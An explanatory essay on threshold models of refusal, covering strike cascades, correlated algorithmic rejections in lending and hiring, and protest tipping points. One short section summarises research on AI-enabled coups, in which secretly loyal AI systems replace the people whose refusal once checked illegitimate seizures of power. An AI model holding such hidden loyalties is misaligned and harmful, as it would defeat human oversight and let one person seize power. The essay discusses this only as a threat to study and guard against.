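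Biggs's best evidence for thresholds is the order in which groups organised. He had founding dates and wages for 146 unions and local branches of the Knights. Two thirds of those with the best-paid members existed before 1886, while half of those with the worst-paid members appeared in the last three months of the upsurge. Employers could easily replace unskilled workers, so these workers had reason to wait until many others had joined. Clerks also organised late, but Biggs thinks they held back because they had a better chance of individual promotion.

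Biggs used wages as a separate indication of who would be cautious, which avoids some of the circularity in inferring people's thresholds from when they acted. But skilled workers may have organised first because they had more experience of running unions, or because activists approached them first. All the groups were also preparing for the same date, so a worker who stopped on 1 May might have been responding to the growing movement or following the plan.

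The railway freight handlers' strike shows influence more directly. Workers at one company struck first and marched to other depots, and the number on strike grew from 400 to 1,500 within a few hours. Men at some depots cheered and stopped work as soon as the marchers approached. Others seemed reluctant until they saw the size of the crowd. At one depot the men locked themselves in, but they joined the strike after the marchers returned with reinforcements and pulled down the doors.

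### What the sizes of strikes reveal

If refusals spread from one workplace to another, this might affect how often strikes of different sizes occur. In *Strikes as Forest Fires*, Biggs (2005) tested this idea on 341 strikes in Chicago between 1881 and 1886. He found that the number of strikes involving at least x firms roughly followed a power law,

N(x) = c × x^(−b),

where c depends on the total number of strikes and b was 0.92. Under a power law, the chance that a strike will at least double in size is 2^(−b), whatever size it has already reached. For these strikes it was 53 per cent. A strike at one firm had about an even chance of reaching a second, and a strike at 50 firms had about an even chance of reaching 100.

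Biggs also grouped strikes that began on consecutive days into waves. Four fifths of the 163 waves contained only one strike, but the wave of early May 1886 combined 115 strikes and nearly 69,000 workers. The value of b for waves was 0.75, which gives a 59 per cent chance of doubling. The largest wave involved 714 firms, and the formula predicts about one wave of that size among 163, so the strikes of May 1886 fit the same pattern as the smaller ones. If the pattern holds, nobody could have told from a wave's early size alone whether it would stop at ten firms or reach several hundred.

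In Paris, Biggs found a similar pattern among strikes from 1890 to 1899, but only for those that had spread beyond one firm. In Paris 15 per cent of strikes did so, compared with 38 per cent in Chicago. Those that did were more likely to keep growing, with a 65 per cent chance of doubling. Grouping the strikes into waves made little difference.

Biggs compares this with a simple model of forest fires, in which trees slowly grow on a grid and an occasional spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. Fire sizes in this model also follow a power law. So do cascade sizes in two threshold models, Watts's networks when people have few contacts and the case Fontanari solved of a very large group with one instigator and evenly spread thresholds. But b is about 0.13 in Biggs's example of the forest fire model and 0.5 in the two threshold models, so all three produce more large events, relative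 to small ones, than Biggs found among strikes in either city.

A power law could also arise without influence if strikes spread to every firm in an industry, so that strike sizes reflected industry sizes. Biggs checked this against an 1880s list of Chicago businesses and found that industry sizes followed a different distribution. He acknowledges that there may be other explanations.

Later work makes the pattern look less distinctive. In *The Distribution of Strike Size*, Campolieti and Ramos (2023) examined eight sets of strikes from Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United States between 1881 and 1977, measuring size by working days lost. Mixtures of two or three lognormal distributions generally fitted the full range of sizes well. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. Among the largest strikes, they could not distinguish a power law from the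 upper part of a single lognormal in six of the eight sets. A lognormal distribution can arise when many unrelated factors multiply a strike's size, even if no strike sets off another.

Biggs had suggested that a power law might be a sign of spontaneous strikes and might disappear once unions began to call strikes by ballot. But Campolieti and Ramos found that a power law also described the largest strikes after the Second World War, when formal bargaining was well established. This tests Biggs's suggestion only indirectly, because they measured strikes by working days lost, which depend on how long a strike lasts as well as how many people join it. Their finding still suggests that strike sizes are weak evidence of a cascade without information about who influenced whom.

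### If rulers needed fewer people

Refusal by soldiers, officials or workers matters only if somebody needs their help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who wants to seize power illegally has until now needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse. Advanced AI systems loyal to one leader could replace enough of these people that refusal would no longer be an obstacle. The danger would be greater if the loyalty were secret, because others might rely on the systems without knowing about it.

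The history of armies partly supports this argument. In the 40 cases Croissant and colleagues studied, rulers usually fell when their armies refused to use force for them, but nearly half of the armies did use it. AI could therefore remove a real but already unreliable check on rulers. Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other things, that developers design AI systems to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders inspect the systems for hidden loyalties.

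Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude compares Claude to the many people whose help a seizure of power has traditionally required, including soldiers who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power is being gained openly and by a fair process, and whether it remains subject to checks such as courts and elections. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, so it is not evidence that Claude would refuse in practice.

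## System-wide refusal without a cascade: shared causes and shared models

A whole group may refuse without anyone influencing anyone else, just as the people in Weber's example all open their umbrellas when it rains. Granovetter accepted that his model in effect fails in such cases, where nearly all thresholds are at 0 or 100 per cent. But he did not require other people to be the main influence. A man who opens his umbrella once a tenth of the people on the street have opened theirs has a threshold of 10 per cent, even if the rain is almost his whole reason.

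This condition is hard to check just by watching. Suppose 100 people all start opening their umbrellas at the first drop of rain, but each finishes at a different moment. Granovetter suggested estimating a person's threshold by counting how many others acted first. Here that method would give thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the same as in his example of a 100-person riot, even though every true threshold is zero.

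### Ten lenders and one applicant

Suppose ten lenders each refuse 10 per cent of loan applicants, and none of them knows what the others decide. If every applicant has the same 10 per cent chance of refusal at every lender, regardless of the other outcomes, the probability that all ten refuse a given person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Real applicants differ, and a Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how a probability varies from person to person. It has two parameters, a and b, and its height at a probability p is proportional to

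p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

The average of the beta distribution is a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the average chance of refusal is still 10 per cent, but few applicants have a chance close to that. About 62 per cent have less than a 1 per cent chance of refusal by any given lender, while 1.4 per cent have more than a 90 per cent chance.

An applicant whose chance is p gets ten refusals with probability p^10. Averaged over all applicants, this comes to

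(0.1/1) × (1.1/2) × (2.1/3) × ... × (9.1/10) ≈ 0.013.

Each factor is the chance that the next lender refuses someone whom all the earlier ones refused. It rises from 10 per cent for the first lender to 55 for the second, 70 for the third and 91 for the tenth, because each refusal makes it more likely that the applicant is someone lenders usually refuse. Among ten million applicants, about 130,000 would get ten refusals, compared with practically none if the lenders decided independently. Each lender still refuses one applicant in ten, so it would notice nothing unusual in its own records.

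The table keeps the average at 10 per cent and varies how strongly the lenders' decisions are correlated.

| Correlation between any two lenders | Applicants whom all ten refuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1 | 1 in 59,000 |
| 0.5 (the example above) | 1 in 76 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

### When decision makers share a model

Lenders may agree because they have all noticed the same real risk or because they use the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, explain why firms might choose the same algorithm even when this leaves them worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under certain conditions, the algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet the two firms together hire worse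 candidates than if both had ranked the candidates themselves. A firm that picks first with the algorithm leaves a weaker pool for its rival, and a rival using the same ranking adds no independent judgment. Because each firm would adopt the algorithm even if the other did not, its threshold for adoption is zero, and both can end up using it without a cascade.

That result concerns the quality of the people hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan also note that a shared algorithm could exclude some applicants altogether. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In one experiment, they trained models on German credit records to predict whether a borrower was a good risk and whether the loan was above a certain size. Some pairs of models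 learned from the same people's records and others from separate random samples. Accuracy was nearly identical, but the models that shared records generally failed the same people more often.

Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models adapted from a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained only on those photographs. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's broader training kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of the small photograph collection.

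Systems sold by different companies can also fail together. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others on eleven datasets of speech, faces and written text, with three competing systems for each. On one speech dataset, the three systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9 per cent. All eleven datasets showed an excess of joint errors, and upgrades did little to reduce it. When a system improved, only 10 per cent of its newly correct answers were on cases that both its rivals had got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of its earlier errors.

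Some of the excess may come from difficult cases, since any system could fail on a mumbled recording. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one system may be easy for another. They also found that dermatologists diagnosing skin conditions from photographs were even more likely than the models to all get a case right or all get it wrong, so people can fail together without sharing software.

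Whether an applicant benefits from trying more lenders depends on what causes the models' errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by random choices during training from errors caused by the training data. Retraining the model for each lender gives the applicant a fresh chance if the errors come from random choices, but achieves little if they come from the data. Suppose reliable borrowers of some unusual type make up 1 per cent of applicants, and all ten lenders train their models on the same 100 records. There is a 37 per cent chance that the records include no such borrower, in which case all ten models may reject every such borrower who applies. With 500 records, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent.

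### Job applicants whom every model rejects

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with computer games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking. On average, its models recommended against 42 per cent of applications, which employers were then unlikely to consider. Of the 35,712 people who applied for exactly four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent and made at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Of the 522 who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, against an expected 0.02 per cent or so. These expected figures are rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but the paper still found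 a significant excess after allowing for that variation.

An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so models for different employers often assessed the same results and had many chances to agree. The researchers compared their findings with an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Unanimous rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the firms had decided independently, so the researchers suggest that the excess in their own study may be distinctive of centralised screening. But the earlier experimenters had tried to make their fictitious applicants equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because it gave the firms little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, which the 2026 study could not measure, and some of those whom every model rejected may have been poor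 candidates for all the jobs they tried.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so nobody faced a system-wide refusal. But an applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

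Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been unrelated, although some of the résumés may have suited no firm. The newest models in the simulation dated from 2024, and today's models would agree even more if the link between accuracy and shared errors still holds.

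Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without a job. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm, because a firm that loses its first choice moves on to the next. A shared algorithm does exclude more people if every firm hires everyone above a fixed score and no one else. Loans are probably closer to the fixed-score case than jobs are, since a lender who turns down one applicant doesn't have to find another. Refusals of orders are closer still, because nothing guarantees that a fixed number of soldiers will obey.

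### Why a complete record may not be enough

In the lenders' example, nobody knew what anyone else had decided. Now suppose instead that all applicants are alike and the lenders copy one another, as banks do in an informational cascade. The first lender refuses 10 per cent of applicants at random. Each later one refuses with probability

(0.1 + number of earlier refusals) / (1 + number of earlier decisions).

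The second lender therefore refuses 55 per cent of those whom the first refused, and the third refuses 70 per cent of those whom the first two both refused, the same percentages as before. The copying rule is a version of Pólya's urn, a standard model of contagion, and it gives each possible sequence of ten decisions exactly the probability that the Beta distribution gives it. An analyst with a complete record of a million applicants, including the order of the decisions, could not tell whether the lenders were copying one another or responding to a shared cause.

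The economist Charles Manski called a related difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who doesn't understand mirrors and sees a man and his reflection move together cannot tell which is moving the other. Similarly, when members of a group behave alike, it can be hard to tell whether they influence one another or share the same circumstances.

Suppose 10 per cent of train drivers refuse to work at depots with a mild roster and 50 per cent at depots with a harsh one. The harsh roster may add 40 points by itself. Alternatively, it may add only 20, while every 10 points of refusal at a depot make each driver there 5 points more likely to refuse. In that case, the share refusing, m, satisfies

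m = 0.05 + 0.5m under the mild roster, and

m = 0.25 + 0.5m under the harsh one.

The solutions are again 10 and 50 per cent, so the figures fit both explanations equally well.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that data on behaviour cannot reveal a group's influence on its members if the attributes that define the group also determine the circumstances that affect them directly. This applies to the drivers, because their depot determines their roster. The data also cannot reveal influence if the attributes and the circumstances are unrelated, since all groups then face the same circumstances on average. Influence is easier to detect between these extremes. If the roster mainly hurts drivers with young children, and some depots have more of them, an analyst can check whether childless drivers at those depots also refuse more often. That would suggest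 influence, unless the depots differ in some other way.

People also choose whom they spend time with. If a driver and his three closest friends all refuse, he may have followed them, or the four may have become friends because they all dislike taking orders. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. Because of it, a cluster of refusals among friends is weak evidence that refusal spread between them.

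### Evidence that can separate influence from a shared cause

Timing can help distinguish a shared cause from a cascade when an analyst knows who could have learned what. When it rains, people who cannot see anyone else open their umbrellas about as quickly as those who can. A refusal that spreads between depots should reach well-connected ones first and isolated ones late or never. If drivers at an isolated depot refuse within the same hour as everyone else, they are probably responding to the same news. If well-connected depots refuse first, the cause is harder to identify, because news often travels through the same contacts as influence.

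Experiments can distinguish copying from a shared cause more clearly. Suppose a regulator hid earlier decisions from the ten lenders. If the lenders had been responding to real differences between applicants, 1.3 per cent of applicants would still get ten refusals, compared with one in ten billion if the lenders had been copying one another. The regulator could also tell the first lender to refuse applicants picked at random. The second lender would then refuse 10 per cent of those applicants if there was a shared cause and 55 per cent if it was copying the first.

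Milgram's actors were planted refusers in this sense, and Centola varied who saw whom by assigning health buddies at random. In a street experiment that Granovetter cites, Stanley Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz (1969) planted groups of different sizes on a New York pavement to stare up at a window. The share of passers-by who looked up rose from 42 per cent when one person stared to 86 per cent when fifteen did. The window was the same each time, so the rise must come from the size of the group.

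In a real protest, it is easier to change what people believe about others than to plant participants. *Protests as strategic games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports on an attempt to change such beliefs, the Hong Kong experiment that found students less keen to march when they learned that more of their peers planned to go. The researchers first asked students about their own plans and how many others they expected to take part, and rewarded accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random subset what others were planning, then asked again about expected turnout. Because the subset was random, the students in it had, on average, the same politics and friends as the rest. Some had guessed too low and others too high, so the researchers could study the effects of both higher and lower expectations.

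Someone who surveyed only the marchers might easily have concluded that expecting a large crowd draws people out, because marchers tend to share political views and have friends who march, which looks like contagion. But a shared cause can bring many people out together even while the expectation of a large crowd keeps some others at home. Expectations about turnout did influence people in this experiment, but in the opposite direction from the one Granovetter's simple model assumes.

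The result may not extend to people who watch their friends act. In a later experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues paid some Hong Kong students to attend a march in 2017 (*Persistent Political Engagement*, 2021). Those students were more likely to march again the following year, but only if enough of the people in their social network had also been offered payment. A large expected turnout may therefore discourage people from marching, while marching with people they know may encourage them.

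### Stopping a refusal that has no links to break

The two explanations for the drivers' refusals fit the same figures but imply different results if the company stops drivers at the harsh depots from learning what their colleagues are doing. If the roster alone causes the refusals, 50 per cent will still refuse. If the drivers also influence one another, refusals will drop to 25 per cent. To reduce them further, the company would have to change the roster.

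A shared cause can be easier to deal with than a cascade if one person or organisation controls it. A single software update could end the refusals of ten lenders that use the same model. Until then, an applicant gains nothing by going to an eleventh lender that uses that model, and may gain little by going to one that uses a different model trained on the same data.

Refusals with a shared cause also tend to end when the cause does, just as people close their umbrellas when the rain stops, but a completed cascade can outlast its trigger. If a false rumour leads a whole workforce to refuse, and everyone returns to work as soon as the company disproves it, the rumour was probably a shared cause. If they stay out, they may be responding to one another, although they may also have found a new grievance or not believe the company.

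If ten lenders use identical models and receive the same application, a forecaster can learn what all ten will decide by testing one of them. If the lenders instead watch one another, the forecaster needs to know how each responds to the others' refusals and which will decide first.

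## Forecasting a cascade: measuring thresholds, and the record so far

Someone forecasting how many people will refuse has to define the group and what counts as refusing, estimate the members' thresholds, calculate where a cascade would stop, and check how much the result changes if the estimates are slightly wrong. The calculation is the easy step because it only requires applying F repeatedly.

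A forecast depends on how the forecaster defines both the group that people compare themselves with and the act of refusal. Suppose ten drivers refuse a roster at a depot of 50, and the railway employs 1,000 drivers. Drivers who compare themselves with their own depot see 20 per cent refusing, while those who follow the whole company see 1 per cent. A forecaster who picks the wrong group could predict a cascade that never comes, or miss one that does. A count of formal refusals will also miss drivers who call in sick because they dislike the roster, although their colleagues may know why they are absent.

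### Reading thresholds from the order in which people acted

Granovetter thought thresholds were hard to measure before people act, and compared them to demand in economics. Economists rarely see what a shopper would buy at every price, but they can infer a good deal from purchases and from what they know about shoppers. Granovetter's method estimates a person's threshold by counting how many others acted first, so a driver who refused after 30 others has an estimated threshold of 30.

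By itself, this only restates the order of events. It becomes useful if thresholds are related to traits a forecaster can learn in advance, such as age or length of service. A regression, a statistical method for predicting one quantity from others, can estimate that relationship in groups that have already acted. The forecaster then uses it to predict the thresholds of a group that has not yet acted, and simulates the cascade.

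David Dozier used thresholds to predict the adoption of family planning in Korean villages, in a 1977 doctoral thesis that Granovetter describes. His data covered 23 villages and gave the month in which each woman first adopted family planning, if she did, between 1964 and 1973. He fitted regressions to 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. When a regression explained less than half of the variance in the observed thresholds, its predictions were worse than those of ordinary methods that ignored thresholds. When it explained more than half, its predictions were far better than those of the other methods, and many were close to 100 per cent accurate.

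Granovetter urged caution about this result. A forecaster in 1964 could not have used some of the characteristics in the regressions, because nobody could have measured them before the period began. Those characteristics were also closely correlated with the thresholds they were supposed to predict. The test was also very small, covering only five villages.

A weak regression might do badly because it gives everyone with the same characteristics the same threshold, so its predictions vary less than real thresholds do. If it explains half the variance, the standard deviation of its predictions is √0.5, or 71 per cent, of the true figure. The railway drivers' thresholds averaged 25 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, so the predicted thresholds would have a standard deviation of 10.6, which is below the critical value of 12.2. The forecast would be that about 1 per cent of drivers refuse,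 when in fact they all would. The regression would have to explain about two thirds of the variance to get this right, unless the forecaster added random variation of the right size back to the predictions.

### Why people look harder to persuade than they are

Suppose three colleagues all know one another. One is an instigator, and each of the others will refuse after seeing one refusal. The last to refuse will already have seen two refusals, so inferring thresholds from the order of events would give that person a threshold of 2 instead of 1. *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) shows that errors of this kind are very common.

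The record of a cascade shows most people's thresholds only as a range. If a driver kept working when he saw three refusals, then looked again, saw seven and refused, his threshold could be anything from four to seven. Researchers usually record it as seven. They can be sure of a person's threshold only if the number of refusals rose by exactly one between the last time he looked without acting and the time he acted. In simulated networks of 1,000 people with 12 contacts each on average, about 721 people acted, but only 113 of them met this condition. With 20 contacts each, 983 acted and 13 met it. In another simulation, everyone was ready to act once 20 per cent of their contacts had, but the usual method recorded about a tenth of them as waiting until all their contacts had acted.

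Berry and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They studied the spread of 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users and could not determine the exact threshold in about 20 per cent of adoptions. For two in five hashtags, changing how they handled this uncertainty reversed the conclusion about whether encouragement from contacts helped the hashtag spread.

Such errors can ruin a forecast by making a cascade look much more fragile than it is. In a railway with 1,000 drivers and no fine, 48 instigators refuse on the first day and 41 more drivers join on the second. The usual method gives all 41 a threshold of 48, although their real thresholds lie anywhere from 1 to 48. If a forecaster applies these figures to a workforce that is identical except that one instigator is ill, only 47 drivers refuse on the first day, and the forecaster predicts that nobody will follow them. But nearly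 all of the 41 would still join, and the refusal would spread to everyone.

Berry and colleagues suggest fitting the regression only to people whose thresholds are certain, then using it to predict everyone else's. In their simulations, the usual method's errors were 3.1 to 8.1 times the smallest possible, and this remedy cut them to between 1.15 and 1.35 times. But the simulated thresholds depended on a characteristic the researchers could observe, and real thresholds may not. The remedy also doesn't correct for people who act late for unrelated reasons. For example, a driver who was on leave when the refusals began will look as if he had been waiting for his colleagues to refuse.

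Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011), in *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, measured thresholds during the Spanish protests of May 2011, which brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets of 59 cities on 15 May. They tracked 87,569 Twitter users for a month. They defined each user's threshold as the share of the accounts they followed that had already posted about the protests when the user first did. The thresholds were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, with peaks at 0 and 50 per cent.

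Most users joined after a sudden rise in the number of their contacts taking part, which the researchers call a recruitment burst. Users with low thresholds did not need one. Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues take this as evidence that bursts create a sense of urgency. They may be right, but the usual method also overstates thresholds most during a burst. Someone who puts his phone down for an hour may come back to find that ten more contacts have joined, when one would have been enough to persuade him.

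Only about 2 per cent of the users never posted about the protests, at least partly because the researchers built their sample from people who had sent protest messages. For the same reason, the data provide very little information about the thresholds of people who stayed out. The researchers wrote that the study does not help to predict when such a mobilisation will happen again.

### Asking people before they act

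When one person in a crowd of a hundred riots and nobody follows, an observer can infer only that each of the other 99 needed to see more than one rioter. What happens next time depends on whether they needed two or ninety, and the only direct way to find out is to ask them.

People who intend to refuse have good reason to hide it. A driver who tells a surveyor that he would join 50 colleagues in refusing may also be telling the railway that he is thinking of disobeying. Others may exaggerate their courage, or may never have thought about the question. Granovetter also noted that people may be unable to tell 15 per cent of a crowd from 20, in which case someone with a threshold of 17 will in practice act at 15. Respondents are also likely to round their answers. If 8 per cent of them answer "10 per cent" and the rest answer "20 per cent" or more, the calculation will show a cascade stopping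 at the gap, even if the gap exists only because of rounding.

A surveyor can make it safer to answer honestly by using chance to disguise each answer. Suppose each driver tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether he would refuse alongside 50 others. Nobody can tell from a yes what any particular driver intends. If 60 out of 100 say yes, about 50 of them probably did so because of the coin. That leaves 10 yeses from the other 50 drivers, so the estimate is that 20 per cent would refuse. This estimate is less precise than one from honest answers to a direct question. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 10 percentage points with the coin, compared with 4 without it.

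### How good a survey would have to be

Even perfect honesty is not enough near a tipping point. Imagine a very large workforce whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent and a standard deviation close to 12.2, where the outcome jumps from about 6 per cent to nearly everyone. A surveyor picks 100 people at random, and each reports his threshold exactly. The standard error of the estimated standard deviation is

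σ/√(2n) = 12.2/√200 ≈ 0.9.

If a workforce's true figure is 12, the estimate could therefore easily be 11, at which hardly anyone refuses, or 13, at which almost everyone does.

The survey's estimate of the average threshold is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Each extra point on the average raises the critical standard deviation by about 0.65. Given both errors, the surveyor knows the distance to the tipping point only to within about 1.2. The table gives the approximate chance that such a survey would give the wrong forecast.

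| True standard deviation of thresholds | Share who would refuse | Chance that a perfect survey of 100 people gives the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 1% | 1% |
| 12 | about 4% | 43% |
| 13 | practically all | 26% |
| 15 | practically all | 3% |

Getting the uncertainty down to 0.1 would take about 14,000 exact answers. Surveying every member of a small group avoids sampling error, but a single mistake can be just as damaging, as Granovetter's two crowds show.

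The first and last rows of the table are more encouraging, because they show that 100 honest answers are plenty when a group is away from the tipping point. A forecaster can check whether it is by repeating the calculation many times, varying the estimated thresholds within their margins of error. If 98 runs in 100 end with almost nobody refusing, the forecast is reliable. If half end near 4 per cent and half near 100, the forecast is an even chance of either outcome. Averaging those runs would give about 52 per cent, a level at which no group would settle.

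### Two experiments in which researchers knew the incentives

Laboratory experiments avoid much of the measurement problem because the researchers set the rewards and penalties themselves. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the program paired people at random, showed each pair a face and asked both people to name it. They earned money if they chose the same name and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one.

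They ran the groups in five pairs, with confederates making up less than 25 per cent of one group and at least 25 per cent of the other. All five smaller minorities failed, including one of 21 per cent, and on average only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. The five larger minorities all succeeded. Those of 25 to 27 per cent won over 72 to 100 per cent of the others, and one of 31 per cent won over everybody. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

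The formula for committed refusers, r = s + (1 − s)F(r), helps explain why the tipping point was near a quarter. Here s is the share of confederates, and F(r) is the chance that any other person chooses the new name when a share r of the group uses it. If people choose whichever name most of their last 12 partners used, and choose at random when there is a tie, the low equilibrium disappears when s passes about 24.2 per cent. Centola and colleagues got 24.3 per cent from simulations of large groups. They took the memory length of about 12 rounds from the participants' behaviour, which makes the agreement with the experiment less remarkable. The result also depends heavily on memory. The same formula puts the tipping point at 16.5 per cent if people remember 5 partners and about 39 per cent if they remember 100. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25 per cent to be universal.

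In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) came closer to testing a forecast. They recruited 1,020 students for 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Preferences then switched one person at a time until everyone would have earned more from green. But anyone whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which was largest for the first people to change, so a group could keep choosing blue even after everyone preferred green.

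If b is the benefit of choosing the better colour and p is the maximum penalty, the level at which changing pays even for someone who does not expect to influence anybody is

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

This tipping threshold is 43 per cent of the group when the benefit is worth 14 per cent of the penalty, and 30 per cent of the group when the benefit is worth 40 per cent of the penalty. The model predicted that groups would change colour if the threshold was below about 35 per cent and keep their existing colour if it was higher.

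| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline with a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline with information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline with smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
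| Baseline with a reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. Andreoni and colleagues partly fitted it to the same data, but it also did well when they fitted it to half of the conditions and tested it on the rest. It also correctly predicted all ten outcomes in the experiment with names and faces. This is the best evidence so far that a threshold model can forecast anything. The test was fairly easy, though, because most of the tipping thresholds the researchers chose were well away from 35 per cent.

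It was also a better test of whether people will go first than of how one change sets off another. In the model, people who expect to speed up the change have lower thresholds. With the researchers' estimates of those expectations, their formula predicts that only about 1 per cent of people in the baseline would go first once they preferred green, compared with about 55 per cent of people offered the larger benefit. The groups with the larger benefit therefore hardly needed a cascade.

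The last five rows are more troubling for a forecaster, because the number of groups that changed ranged from one to five out of six even though the benefit and the penalty were the same as in the baseline. The poll showed people what the others wanted without altering anyone's preferences, and five groups changed. Instant feedback did little to help, and it made people less willing to try green, apparently because they quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue. A forecaster who knew every payoff in these groups would still have needed to know what people expected of one another.

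### The 3.5 per cent figure

Outside the laboratory, the best-known number in this field is 3.5 per cent. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that no government in a sample of historical campaigns had withstood a challenge by that share of its population during a peak event. Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, a BBC article, reported that protests on this scale had never failed to bring about change. Six years later, Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reported that they had "almost always" succeeded. One organiser told the magazine that the figure had become "kind of a golden rule" among activists.

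Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) is more careful with the figure than many people who cite it. It describes the figure as a statistic about past movements, which does not guarantee that a future movement will succeed by reaching it. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–14 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Reaching 3.5 per cent is not necessary either, since most of the nonviolent mass movements that succeeded never did. Chenoweth also thinks organisation, momentum and strategy probably matter as much as numbers and often come before them.

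A record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems when few campaigns have reached the level in question. If twenty had reached it and all had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The choice of campaigns can also affect the record. According to the *3.5% rule* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the critic Alexei Anisin argued that Chenoweth's dataset left out failed nonviolent uprisings, which would make success look more likely. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since widened the dataset and corrected other errors.

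In a threshold model, 3.5 per cent at the peak describes how far participation got, not the tipping point past which it would have kept growing by itself. A government's expected fall may also cause high participation rather than result from it, since people who think a government is about to fall have less to fear from joining a protest. Marchers are usually a small part of a movement's support, and Chenoweth, in a passage quoted by the Commons Library, says nobody can calculate how much support a movement needs without comprehensive opinion polling.

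American protesters still treat the figure as a target. The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?* (2026) reports that organisers often say "We're trying to reach 3.5 percent". For the United States, that means about 12 million people. An estimated 8 million, or 2.3 per cent, attended the "No Kings" rallies against President Donald Trump on 28 March 2026, according to *As Americans Deepen Their Nonviolent Mobilization* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation.

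Organisers put attendance at an earlier round of rallies, in October 2025, at 7 million. Some supporters added the 5 million from that June to reach 12 million, Denver7 reported. Adding the two is a mistake, because the figure refers to a single peak and many people probably attended both. Robert Preuhs, a political scientist, also told the station that most of the research concerns authoritarian regimes. Even 12 million people on one day would therefore be weak grounds for predicting what an elected government will do.

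### Why no single share can be a law

A threshold model can produce a tipping point at any share of a group. If everyone has a threshold of 3.5 per cent, nobody acts until 3.5 per cent do, and then everyone does. If everyone has a threshold of 40 per cent, the tipping point is 40 per cent. A group's tipping point also changes when conditions change. The railway drivers had no tipping point until a large enough fine raised their thresholds.

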